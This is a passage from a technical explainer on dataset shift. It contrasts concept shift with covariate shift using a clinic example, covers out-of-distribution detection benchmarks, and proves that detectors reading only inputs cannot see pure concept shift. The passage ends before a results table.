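Suppose the laboratory keeps its old threshold, and u is whether a patient has recently travelled abroad. Among patients with a fever, 80 percent of those who have travelled are infected, compared with 30 percent of those who haven't. The clinic collected its training data in the holiday season, when 60 percent of its patients with a fever had travelled, but by autumn only 20 percent of them have.

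- Training: P(infected | fever) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.60
- Autumn: P(infected | fever) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.40

If the share of patients with a fever and the infection rate among the others also stay the same, this gives exactly the same numbers as the stricter laboratory in the table. The clinic could not tell which of the two had happened from data on fevers and test results alone.

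But the clinic could start asking about travel. With fever and travel together as the input, P(y|x,u) is the same in both seasons and only P(x,u) has changed. This is covariate shift, so importance weighting works. The training data has 50 patients with a fever, of whom 30 had travelled (24 infected) and 20 had not (6 infected). The weights are 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for the travellers and 0.8/0.4 = 2 for the others. After weighting, the infected patients count as 8 + 12 = 20 out of 50, or 40 percent.

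The same change in the world is therefore pure concept shift if the input is fever alone, and covariate shift if the input is fever and travel. We can't say which kind of shift has occurred until we decide which variables count as the input. Similarly, the program in Widmer and Kubat's computer cluster example had to handle concept drift because its only input was the queue lengths. A program that also received the mix of jobs might have been able to use one fixed rule.

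In principle, we could remove every concept shift by adding a variable to the input. Hinder and colleagues note that real drift means the label still depends on time once we know the input. If we add the date to the input, P(y|x,date) is fixed by construction. But every date in deployment is new, so we would have no training examples from it. Adding a variable helps only if the training data covers the values it takes in deployment. The clinic could reweight its data because some of its summer patients had stayed at home.

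The two causes also need different fixes. When the omitted variable changes, the old labels are still correct, but the clinic needs to know which patients had travelled. When the laboratory changes its threshold, some of the old labels are wrong by the new standard. The clinic then has to relabel its old cases, if the laboratory kept the measurements, or wait for new cases.

### How common concept shift is

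Concept shift seems to harm model performance more than covariate shift does, at least in tables of social and economic data, though most research on shift has concentrated on covariate shift. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models in one place and tested them in another, using five datasets from the US census and traffic records. For example, they trained a model in California to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested it in Puerto Rico.

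One way to separate the effects of a change in P(x) and a change in P(y|x) on a model's accuracy is to compare the two places on a common mixture of inputs, giving the most weight to inputs that occur often in both. If the model is less accurate in the second place even on this mixture, a change in P(y|x) must be responsible for that difference. The rest of the fall in accuracy comes from the change in P(x). The comparison requires labels from both places.

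The study covers 169 pairs of places between which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In its main analysis, a change in P(y|x) accounts for over half of the fall in 87 percent of these pairs, though the figure in the introduction is 80 percent. When the task was to predict whether a taxi journey would take over half an hour, accuracy fell by 16 points between New York and Bogotá, and the method attributed all of the fall to P(y|x). As a check, Liu and colleagues also created a covariate shift by changing the proportions of younger and older people within California, and the method attributed none of the resulting 11-point fall to P(y|x).

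These percentages don't measure how common concept shift is in general, because the pairs come from a handful of prediction tasks, many share a state, and the analysis left out pairs where accuracy fell only slightly. Nearly all of the shifts are also between places. In the one shift over time that the paper features, for public health insurance in New York between 2010 and 2017, changes in P(y|x) accounted for only 13 percent of the fall in accuracy. Still, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in 2025), a later version of the study, found that concept shift was the most common kind across eight datasets and 172 pairs.

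Liu and colleagues suspect that omitted variables are the main reason. A photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, while a census record leaves out much of what determines someone's income. They tested this on the shift from California to Puerto Rico. Models trained in the two places disagreed most about college graduates in fields such as business, law and education. Liu and colleagues guessed that language mattered in these jobs, since most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. The dataset didn't include English proficiency, so they added it from the census records, and the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points.

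This is the travel example with real data. Once English proficiency is included as an input, the relation between inputs and income is much the same in both places. But adding it made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota, so something else had changed there.

### Finding the features that changed

A table may have hundreds of columns, and it would help to know which of them have a new relation to the label. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, propose a method for this called SGShift, first released in 2025. It keeps the old model and uses labelled deployment data to learn a correction. When the label is yes or no, the corrected model is

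new log-odds = old log-odds + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … ,

with one coefficient δ for each feature. A penalty on the size of the coefficients pushes most of them to zero, and the features that keep a non-zero coefficient are the ones whose relation to the label appears to have changed. For the clinic, the log-odds of infection with a fever fall from ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 to ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41. The coefficient for fever should therefore be about −0.81, and any other features the clinic records should get zero.

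With correlated features or little data, some coefficients will be non-zero by chance. A variant, SGShift-K, gives each feature a synthetic "knockoff" that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the label. It selects a feature only if that feature does clearly better than its knockoff.

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on three hospital datasets. They generated artificial labels and changed the effect of randomly chosen features in the deployment half, so they knew which features had changed. They then measured how well each method ranked the changed features above the unchanged ones. When few features had changed, SGShift-K's average AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.99, depending on the dataset and models, compared with 0.67 to 0.76 for a method based on Liu and colleagues' comparison of two separately trained models. SGShift-K still scored higher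 when more than 60 percent of the features had changed, although it assumes that few do. On one dataset, with only 100 labelled deployment examples, it found over half of the changed features at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

The results on real labels are harder to judge, because nobody knows which relations changed. Lyu and colleagues found 87 cases in which an income model trained in one US state did worse in another. In every case, a correction using fewer than half of the features recovered 90 percent of the lost performance, and in many cases fewer than 5 percent were enough. In the hospital datasets, reweighting for covariate shift recovered at most 15 percent of the lost performance, though Lyu and colleagues think the samples were probably too small for the weights to work well.

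For COVID-19 patients before and after the Omicron variant, SGShift ranked respiratory failure highest, which had become a weaker sign that a patient would be hospitalised. This is consistent with Omicron being less able to infect lung cells. But SGShift can only select features that are in the table. If the Puerto Rico data had no column for English proficiency, it could at best select education or occupation. Lyu and colleagues say that it finds differences in prediction and is not designed to identify causes.

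### When P(x) and P(y|x) both change

Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that shifts in both P(x) and P(y|x) were rarer than the other kinds and could not yet be solved. The claim about rarity hasn't held up well. When Liu and colleagues moved a model of accident severity from California to Oregon, 60 percent of the fall in accuracy came from the shift in P(y|x) and 40 percent from the shift in P(x).

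A shift that changes both P(y|x) and P(x|y) can't be corrected without deployment labels or further assumptions. The correction for covariate shift works because P(y|x) carries over from the training data, and the correction for prior shift works because P(x|y) does. If neither carries over, the training labels don't constrain the deployment labels.

Labels from deployment make the problem much easier, but we still need assumptions to get by with a small number of them. Liu and colleagues' comparison requires inputs that occur in both places, since the data can't show how P(y|x) changed at an input that one place never has. SGShift assumes that a simple correction involving few features is enough. If that is true, Lyu and colleagues prove that the squared error of the estimated coefficients is at most proportional to

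a log(K) / n,

where a is the number of coefficients that should be non-zero, K is the total number of coefficients and n is the number of labelled deployment examples. Going from 100 features to 10,000 only doubles log(K), so about twice as many labels are enough for the same guarantee.

When the input–label relation never stops changing, it is useful to assume a limit on how fast it changes. Widmer and Kubat give the extreme case of a rule that switches at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example, which no program could follow. They also report Helmbold and Long's result for rules that separate the classes with a flat boundary in n dimensions. To keep the error rate below ε, the share of inputs on which each rule disagrees with the next can be at most a constant times ε²/n. Halving the acceptable error therefore cuts the tolerable speed of change to a quarter.

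Some methods need no deployment labels but make stronger assumptions. Lyu and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Chen, Zaharia and Zou for cases where only some features shift. It assumes that the other features keep the same distribution given the shifted features and the label. Suppose the clinic also records coughs. Among patients with a fever, 80 percent of the infected and 30 percent of the uninfected have a cough, and these rates stay the same. If half of this month's patients with a fever have a cough, the infected share π among them satisfies 0.8π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.5, so π is 40 percent. This works no matter how much the number of fevers, or the infection rate among patients with a fever, has changed.

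The equation would not work for the stricter laboratory. The patients are the same as before, so 60 percent of those with a fever still have a cough, and the equation gives an infected share of 60 percent, but the laboratory reports 40 percent. Some patients who would once have counted as infected now count as uninfected. They still cough, so the cough rate among the "uninfected" has risen and the assumption is false.

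## Semantic and non-semantic shift in out-of-distribution detection

Suppose an image classifier trained on photographs of dogs and cats receives a pencil sketch of a dog and a photograph of a fox. Neither looks much like the training data. The classifier should still label the sketch "dog", but it should give the fox no label, because neither "dog" nor "cat" is correct.

The classical types of shift don't help much with this choice. Their corrections adjust a classifier's answers to a new mixture of cases, and they assume that the right answer is always one of the training classes. Research on out-of-distribution detection therefore mostly distinguishes semantic shift, where inputs come from classes that were absent in training, from non-semantic shift, where known classes appear in a new form. Many papers call non-semantic shift "covariate shift", although the classical term covers any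 change in P(x) that leaves P(y|x) the same, including a rise in the number of fevers.

The two types of shift are also studied in different fields. Yang and colleagues explain that researchers in domain adaptation and domain generalisation try to keep classifiers accurate when known classes look different. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection try to identify inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". A food classifier, for example, should reject a selfie instead of naming the most similar dish.

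### Two ways to define the split

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, define the two types by comparing lists of classes. Let {y} be the set of classes in the training data. Data with a semantic shift comes from a distribution p_out(x,ȳ) whose classes satisfy

{ȳ} ∩ {y} = ∅,

which means that the two sets have no class in common. Data with a non-semantic shift comes from a distribution p_out(x,y) over the same classes as before. Taken literally, this could include any change among known classes, such as more dogs and fewer cats. But Hsu and colleagues add that the classes appear in different forms, such as cartoons or sketches.

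Yang and colleagues instead describe the shift as a change in "either the marginal distribution P(X), or both P(Y) and P(X)". They call a shift in P(X) alone covariate shift, and their examples are new styles, new domains and images that an attacker has altered to fool the classifier. A shift in both is semantic shift, for example when new classes appear.

This leaves out a change in P(Y) alone, because Yang and colleagues hold that a shift in P(Y) "naturally triggers" one in P(X). That is usually true if each class looks the same as before, since more cats mean more pictures of cats, but it isn't true in general. When the clinic's laboratory raised its threshold, the share of infected patients fell from 20 to 15 percent, while the share with a fever stayed at 25 percent.

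### Which type is easier to detect

Hsu and colleagues tested detectors on each type of shift separately. They split the 345 classes of DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles, into two halves, A and B, and trained a classifier only on photographs from half A. Photographs from half B had a semantic shift, sketches from half A had a non-semantic shift, and sketches from half B had both. They repeated this with infographics and quick line drawings in place of the sketches.

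One of their four detectors was the softmax baseline, which uses the classifier's largest class probability. Another was a new method called DeConf-C. Hsu and colleagues argue that a softmax probability takes for granted that the input comes from the training distribution. If we write d_in for that event, the classifier computes

P(y | d_in, x) = P(y, d_in | x) / P(d_in | x).

For a strange image, the numerator might be 0.09 and the denominator 0.1, so the classifier outputs a probability of 0.9 even though the image is probably not from the training distribution. DeConf-C trains a network whose output for each class is one learned function divided by another, and uses the largest numerator as its score. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that this structure doesn't guarantee that the two functions will behave like the two probabilities.

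The AUROCs for telling each set from familiar photographs were as follows:

| Unfamiliar images | Type of shift | Softmax baseline | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | Semantic | 0.751 | 0.698 |
| Sketches, known classes | Non-semantic | 0.755 | 0.845 |
| Sketches, new classes | Both | 0.818 | 0.891 |
| Infographics, known classes | Non-semantic | 0.796 | 0.890 |
| Infographics, new classes | Both | 0.821 | 0.909 |
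| Line drawings, known classes | Non-semantic | 0.788 | 0.969 |
| Line drawings, new classes | Both | 0.805 | 0.974 |

Semantic shift alone was the hardest for all four detectors to detect. DeConf-C beat the baseline on every new style but did worse on new classes in a familiar style. Its high scores on line drawings came almost entirely from the style, since new classes raised the AUROC by only 0.005. A third detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average features of each known class. It separated random noise from photographs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, but scored only 0.536 on photographs of new classes.

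Hsu and colleagues wanted their detectors to flag both types of shift, so they counted a high AUROC on sketches as a success. The same result is a fault in a detector that should reject only new classes, because DeConf-C would reject many sketches of dogs before it rejected a photograph of a fox.

### What detectors respond to

Many tests of out-of-distribution detection treat one dataset as familiar and another as novel. The images in the novel dataset often also differ in style or source, and its classes may not be new. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that almost 60 percent of one widely used novel dataset overlaps in meaning with ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs used to train the classifiers.

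Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a cleaner test of semantic shift. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, taken from a collection of about 21,000. Yang and colleagues picked new classes from the same collection so that the photographs would be similar in style. They removed classes that only seemed new. An earlier dataset, for example, had counted "pastry dough" as novel even though "dough" was a known class. They also removed classes that people can't reliably tell apart in photographs, such as violas and violins. This left 31,807 images from 637 classes.

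They then tested nine detectors on 13 networks. On an older dataset of new classes, a recent detector called ASH-B had an AUROC of 0.901, compared with 0.846 for the softmax baseline. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B had 0.795 and the baseline 0.798, and no detector beat the baseline by a full percentage point.

The detectors did worse when they had to tell new classes from known classes shown in a new style. With ImageNet-OOD as the novel set and sketches of known classes as the familiar set, all nine AUROCs were below 0.5. The baseline scored 0.464, and a detector based on distance to the nearest training images scored 0.263, which means it rated a sketch of a known class as more novel than a photograph of a new one about 74 percent of the time.

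Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky checked whether the sketches were more different from the training data than the new classes were. They used a network trained on separate data to measure how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet photograph. They then compared ImageNet-OOD, which contains the new classes, with a set of cartoons, tattoos and other renditions of known classes. At similar distances, three newer detectors were still better at picking out the renditions than the new classes.

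In another example, the classifier still recognised an ostrich with 98 percent confidence in a zoomed-in version of a photograph. A detector called ViM rated the original photograph as more familiar than 99 percent of the images in ImageNet-OOD, but the zoomed-in version as more familiar than only 62 percent.

They also ran seven detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so no image should be more familiar than any other, and the AUROC should be about 0.5. The AUROC was about 0.5 for new classes, but the detectors rated blurred photographs as more novel than ordinary ones and noisy photographs as less novel. At least some of the detectors' response to style therefore does not depend on what the network learned.

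*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain these results. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and used dogs as the new class. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network only had to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so it didn't need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers measure whether the features are unusual or whether the classifier is uncertain about the label. A photograph of a new class can have ordinary features and get a confident label, while an ambiguous photograph of a known class can make the classifier uncertain.

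They also trained an "oracle" to separate familiar from novel images using the network's features and labelled examples of both, which real detectors don't have. On the harder datasets, including ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle couldn't separate the two sets cleanly. A better scoring rule on the same features would therefore still make errors.

In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector's score can be used to tell different kinds of unfamiliar images apart. They used ImageNet as the familiar data and five unfamiliar sets, including corrupted ImageNet photographs, new classes and handwritten digits. They then trained a small network to predict which unfamiliar set an image came from, using only the detector's score. Across ten standard detectors, the network's accuracy was between 17 and 23 percent, about as good as guessing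 among the five sets.

Combining the scores of all ten detectors raised the accuracy to only 34 percent, so a single novelty score gives little indication of whether the classifier should try to answer or refuse. Jaziri and colleagues' own method reached 62 percent. It adds different amounts of noise to an image, removes the noise with a generative model, and compares the results in several ways. However, the network that names the set needs examples of each kind of shift in advance.

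Researchers still disagree on whether a detector should flag a sketch of a known class. *COOkeD* (2025) counts such images as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to classify them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes them among the images to detect, along with images of new classes.

Other researchers avoid the question by having detectors flag whatever the classifier gets wrong. A detector should then flag a sketch only if the classifier misidentifies it. In the tests by Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, the softmax baseline was the best of the nine detectors at this in every comparison.

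### Where the classical types fit

Where a classical shift falls in the two-way split depends on whether we look at the marginal distributions or at the lists of classes:

| Change | Classical type | By marginals (Yang and colleagues) | By classes (Hsu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More patients with a fever | Covariate shift | Semantic, because P(y) also changes | Neither |
| Sketches of dogs and cats | Covariate shift | Covariate | Non-semantic |
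| More dogs and fewer cats | Prior shift | Semantic | Neither |
| Foxes for the first time | Prior shift from zero | Semantic | Semantic |
| Stricter laboratory | Pure concept shift | Neither | Neither |

The first row may be surprising because a textbook case of covariate shift satisfies the formula for semantic shift. When half of the clinic's patients had a fever instead of a quarter, and P(y|x) stayed the same, the share of infected patients rose from 20 to 33 percent, so both marginals changed.

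Sketches are a covariate shift only if P(y|x) for sketches is the same at test time as it was during training. We can't check this from the training data, because it contains no sketches. We assume it because people would have called a sketch of a dog a dog then too.

A new class is an extreme prior shift. Suppose the training photographs were half dogs and half cats, and a tenth of the deployment photographs show foxes. The correction for prior shift multiplies the classifier's probability for each class by P_test(y)/P_train(y). For foxes, this weight would be 0.1/0.001 = 100 if they had been one in a thousand of the training photographs, and 100,000 if they had been one in a million. With no foxes in the training data, the weight is undefined, and the classifier has no probability for "fox" to multiply. Prior shift also assumes that P(x|y) stays the same, but there is no P_train(x|fox)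 because the training data doesn't show what foxes look like.

Estimating the new class frequencies from the classifier's predictions can hide the problem. Suppose the photographs are 45 percent dogs, 45 percent cats and 10 percent foxes, and the classifier labels every dog and cat correctly but labels every fox a dog. It then labels 55 percent of the photographs as dogs, so the confusion-matrix method estimates 55 percent dogs and 45 percent cats, with no sign that anything is wrong.

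A change in the frequencies of known classes can satisfy Yang and colleagues' formula for semantic shift. For example, if dogs rise from 50 to 80 percent of the photographs, P(Y) and P(X) both change, as the formula requires. But no single photograph is novel, so detecting the change requires testing a whole batch.

*COOkeD* closes this gap by requiring P(Y) to change "to the extent that new classes appear". *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) omits such a condition and gives only the formula P_test(Y) ≠ P_train(Y), although it goes on to describe detecting unseen classes.

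Pure concept shift has no cell in the two-way split because the split describes only the marginals, and two quite different joint distributions can have the same marginals. In the clinic's training data, 50 of the 200 patients had a fever, 40 were infected, and 30 were both. Suppose a later group of 200 has the same totals, but only 10 patients are both:

| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
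| Fever | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| No fever | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Now 20 percent of patients with a fever are infected, as are 20 percent of those without one. Fever was a strong sign of infection and is now unrelated to it. But P(X) and P(Y) have not changed, so no shift has occurred under Yang and colleagues' formulas.

### The same names with different definitions

Papers on detection also apply the classical names to the arrival of new classes, often with the classical formulas. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2021) calls it concept shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) calls it semantic shift but defines it with the formula for pure concept shift. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues,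 2025) defines semantic shift as any change in the relation between input and label.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) groups label shift and concept shift under the heading "semantic shift". The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) places new classes under covariate shift.

| Source | Name | Definition | What it is applied to |
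|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Concept shift | P(y\|x) changes, P(x) stays about the same | New classes |
| Wang, Vaze and Han | Semantic shift | P(y\|x) changes, P(x) stays the same | New classes |
| Tamang and colleagues | Semantic shift | P(y\|x) changes, P(x) may or may not | New classes |
| Hodge and colleagues | Semantic shift (label) | P(y) changes, P(x\|y) stays the same | New classes |
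| Hodge and colleagues | Semantic shift (concept) | P(y\|x) changes, P(x) stays the same | Redefined labels |
| *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* | Covariate shift | P(x) changes, the label distribution stays the same | New classes, and known classes that look different |

Tian and colleagues relax Moreno-Torres and colleagues' definition of concept shift, in which P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. They say that P(x) rarely stays exactly the same when P(y|x) changes for images, so they require it to stay only approximately the same, meaning that superficial features such as style may be similar.

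Calling a new class concept shift is partly right. Suppose dogs and foxes are equally likely to produce a particular blurred photograph, and cats never produce it. Training had no foxes, so there the photograph was certainly of a dog. In deployment, with 45 percent dogs and 10 percent foxes, the probability of a dog is 0.45/0.55, or about 82 percent. So P(y|x) has changed for this photograph, as it usually does under prior shift.

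A clear photograph of a fox is harder to describe this way, because nothing like it occurred in training and there is no old P(y|x) to compare with. More generally, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) calls the usual measure of a shift in P(y|x) "ill-defined" when the inputs in training and deployment don't cover the same range. P(x) can also differ even when the style is similar, since a detector can pick out foxes only because their photographs differ from those of dogs and cats.

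The "concept shift score" that Tian and colleagues propose measures something far from concept shift in the classical sense. It compares the direction of an image's features with the directions that the network associates with each class, using the predicted class in place of the true one. Because the score depends only on the image, it can't detect a change in what people call a dog, although it may respond to a fox.

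Wang, Vaze and Han keep the condition that P(x), the distribution of inputs, stays the same. But in one of their tests the known classes are everyday objects and animals, and the unfamiliar images include house numbers and textures, so P(x) clearly changes.

Tamang and colleagues' definition of semantic shift is much wider than their examples. They attribute it to new classes, such as foxes shown to a classifier of dogs and cats. But the clinic's epidemic raised P(infected | fever) from 60 to 90 percent without any new class, and that is also semantic shift by their formula.

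Hodge and colleagues give label shift and concept shift separate formulas, which are close to the classical ones, but they illustrate label shift with a new class and put both kinds of shift under one heading. This could cause trouble in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Suppose the safety case for a driverless car includes the claim that its detector catches semantic shift, and the evidence is a test with road signs that were absent from training. Someone using Hodge and colleagues' definition might think the claim also covers a familiar sign whose legal meaning has changed, even though the test provides no evidence about such signs.

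Hodge and colleagues report that "semantic shift" has another meaning in reinforcement learning, where there are no class labels. It is a change in how the environment responds to the agent's actions, for example when a car's tyres have less grip. A change in what the agent observes, such as a switch from day to night, is called a sensory shift.

The term "label shift" can also mislead. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* defines it as a change in the label distribution while the input distribution stays the same. That definition fits the stricter laboratory, which is pure concept shift. The epidemic is the usual kind of label shift, but the definition excludes it because more fevers change the input distribution.

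Even under the classical definitions, the shift from photographs to sketches has conflicting names. P(x|y) changes because dogs look different in sketches, while P(y) can stay the same. If we treat the animal as the cause of the image, this is concept shift under Moreno-Torres and colleagues' second definition. Because the terms are used in so many conflicting ways, a paper's formula and test data are a better guide to what it studied than the name it gives the shift.

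### When labels keep their meaning

The lack of a cell for concept shift matters little if labels have fixed meanings, as they usually do in image recognition. If every image has exactly one correct label and the labeling rule stays the same, then P(y|x) is always 0 or 1 and never changes. The joint distribution P(y|x)P(x) can then change only through P(x), so concept shift is impossible.

Under this condition, every dataset shift is covariate shift in the classical sense, so *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* can count the arrival of new classes as covariate shift. But the classical term doesn't help us decide what to do, because importance weighting can't correct for sketches or foxes if the training data has neither. The split between semantic and non-semantic shift is more useful here because it separates images the classifier should label from those it should reject.

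One requirement is that the input determines the label, as a clear photograph of a dog usually does. If the input leaves the label uncertain, as a record of a fever does, an omitted variable can still change P(y|x).

People also have to keep using the labels in the same way. Adaloglou and colleagues warn that a fixed list of class names can limit a detector when the meanings of the classes shift, which they say is common after deployment. Their method works without such a list. It clusters the familiar images, compares each image with the words in a dictionary using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and names each cluster by majority vote. On six sets of new classes, its average AUROC was 0.946, compared with 0.925 for a standard method that had the true names. But because it finds the names from the images, it would not detect a change in how people applied an old name to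 the same images.

Whether an input belongs to a new class also depends on how broadly the classes are defined. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give the example of a classifier trained to tell dogs from vehicles. A cat is a new class if the labels are "dog" and "vehicle". But the same classifier could also tell animals from vehicles, and then a cat is a new form of a known class. They removed ambiguous cases like this from ImageNet-OOD.

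With models such as CLIP, the user decides which classes count as in-distribution. CLIP was trained on such a vast range of images that whether an object appeared in its training data is not a useful test of novelty. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the task as finding images that don't belong to any class the user has named. If the user adds "fox" to the list, a photograph of a fox is no longer out-of-distribution, even though the photograph and the model haven't changed.

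In some applications, the model isn't meant to handle unfamiliar images of known classes. Yang and colleagues give medical image classification and game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning as examples. They say that here "distribution" should mean the distribution of inputs, and that the model should not act on anything that differs from its training data. The detector doesn't need to distinguish sketches from foxes, because it should reject both. It still doesn't target pure concept shift, which leaves P(X) unchanged.

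## Why detectors that read only inputs miss pure concept shift

When the clinic's laboratory became stricter, the share of patients with a fever stayed at 25 percent, but the infection rate among those patients fell from 60 to 40 percent. Suppose a monitor counts the fevers in each batch of 100 patients and raises an alarm at 33 or more. About 4.5 percent of batches would set it off by chance before the change, and the same share would after it, because the laboratory's new threshold doesn't affect who has a fever. If half of all patients had a fever, more than 99.9 percent of batches would set it off.

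A more sophisticated input-only monitor would do no better with the stricter laboratory. No detector that reads only inputs can detect a pure concept shift, and the proof is short.

### The proof

An input-only detector computes a score T(X, D, U) from at most three things: the batch of deployment inputs, X = (x₁, …, xₙ); everything left over from training, D, including the labelled training data and the trained model; and a source of random numbers, U, which some detectors need. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold t.

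1. Under pure concept shift, P(x) stays the same, so a batch X drawn after the shift has the same distribution as one drawn before it.
2. D was complete before deployment began, and U has no connection to the labels. The shift therefore changes neither of them, and X, D and U together have the same joint distribution as before.
3. If the arguments of a function have the same joint distribution in two situations, so does its value. The score T(X, D, U) therefore has the same distribution before and after the shift.
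4. The detector's power therefore equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold, and its AUROC is 0.5.

The labelled training data don't help, even though we may be able to estimate the old P(y|x) from them very precisely. Detecting a change requires comparing the old relation with the new one, and neither D nor X contains any information about the new one.

Step 1 requires the whole batch to have the same distribution, which is slightly stronger than requiring it of each input. If fevers used to arrive independently and now arrive in clusters, a detector could notice the clusters even if 25 percent of patients still have a fever overall. The inputs must also contain no trace of the new labels. The clinic's records would contain such a trace if they included return visits and infected patients returned more often.

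Whether a detector catches a shift also depends on which variables it uses. In the travel example, the infection rate among patients with a fever fell from 60 to 40 percent because fewer of them had been abroad. A detector that uses only fevers can't detect this. But the share of patients who had both a fever and a recent trip fell from 15 to 5 percent. If the clinic records travel, an alarm that goes off when eight or fewer patients in a hundred have both has a false-alarm rate of about 3 percent and a power of about 94 percent. In the example of the stricter laboratory, asking patients more questions wouldn't help, because nothing about the patients has changed.

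### When the inputs change a little

Many concept shifts do change P(x), and then a detector can have some power. The limit is the total variation distance between the two distributions of batches, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

"The detector raises an alarm" is one such event. Its probability is the false-alarm rate under the old distribution and the power under the new one, so

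power − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(old batches, new batches).

Randomizing the detector doesn't help, because that only averages over detectors that each satisfy the bound. Computing features, softmax probabilities or anything else from the inputs first doesn't help either, because any event defined by those quantities is also defined by the inputs.

The new strain lowered the share of patients with a fever from 25 to 20 percent. A detector's power is at most its false-alarm rate plus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. For a single patient the distance is 0.05, so a detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has at most 10 percent power. For a batch of 100 the distance is about 0.45, which limits power to about 50 percent. Detectors can't always reach this limit. For example, one that raises an alarm at 17 or fewer fevers has a false-alarm rate of about 4 percent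 and power of about 27 percent. For a batch of 1,000 the distance is about 0.94, and detection becomes easy.

Under pure concept shift the distance is zero for a batch of any size, so collecting more inputs never helps.

### Two deployments with the same inputs

Even when P(x) does change and the detector notices, it can't tell whether the change is harmful. Suppose the clinic uses a simple classifier that predicts an infection whenever a patient has a fever. It was right for 85 percent of the training patients. This month only 10 percent of patients have a fever. There are two possible explanations:

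- Fewer people with a fever are coming in, and the infection rates with and without a fever are as before. The classifier is now right for 90 percent of patients.
- A new strain causes no fever, and 30 percent of patients are infected whether or not they have a fever. The classifier is now right for only 66 percent of patients.

The batches of inputs have the same distribution in both cases, so by the same proof as before, any input-only detector raises an alarm equally often in both. If we tune it to ignore the first case, it will also ignore the second.

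Without further assumptions, the inputs place no limit on accuracy. For any classifier f and any distribution of deployment inputs, accuracy is 100 percent if every true label equals f(x) and zero if every true label differs from f(x). Mixing the two cases can give any accuracy in between. Estimating accuracy from inputs alone therefore requires an assumption about P(y|x), for instance that it hasn't changed. Mougan Navarro's (2025) thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, describes estimating accuracy before labels arrive as extremely hard and often impossible.

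### An experiment with permuted labels

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector called CALD and tests it on pure concept shift. CALD is meant to raise an alarm when a batch of unlabelled inputs comes from a shift that harms accuracy. It was developed for prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which are trained in advance on millions of synthetic tables. Given a new table of labelled examples, a PFN predicts labels for further rows without retraining.

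CALD works by trying to make the model contradict itself. It uses the unlabelled batch and an "anchor", a set of labelled examples from the familiar distribution, and proceeds as follows:

1. Record the model's predictions for the batch.
2. Fine-tune the model's final layers for 50 steps with two aims, which are to predict the anchor's true labels and to disagree with the recorded predictions for the batch.
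3. Measure the loss on the anchor.
4. Compare this loss with the losses from 50 earlier runs on familiar batches, and raise an alarm if it is in the lowest 5 percent.

A low anchor loss counts as a sign of shift because, when the batch resembles the anchor, changing the model's answers on the batch tends to spoil its answers on the anchor. If the batch lies elsewhere, the model can change its answers there with little effect on the anchor loss. The penalty for not disagreeing also depends on the model's confidence. With two classes, it is −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.3 if the model gives its own prediction a probability of 90 percent, but only −ln(0.4) ≈ 0.9 if it gives it 60 percent.

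Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets with two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. With the better of the two models for each dataset, CALD flagged at least 99 percent of shifted batches for six of the seven harmful shifts, and 71 percent for the seventh. It flagged at most 8 percent of batches for four of the seven benign shifts, but nearly all batches for two others. These figures slightly overstate CALD's performance because they chose the learning rate for each dataset using known shifted data, though a fixed rate gave similar average detection performance.

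In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues created two artificial shifts in ten datasets, using TabPFN and a fixed learning rate. For the concept shift, they permuted the labels of the test batch and left the inputs alone. For the prior shift, they resampled the batch to change the class frequencies. The last three columns give CALD's AUROC, and the datasets are in order of how far accuracy fell under the concept shift:

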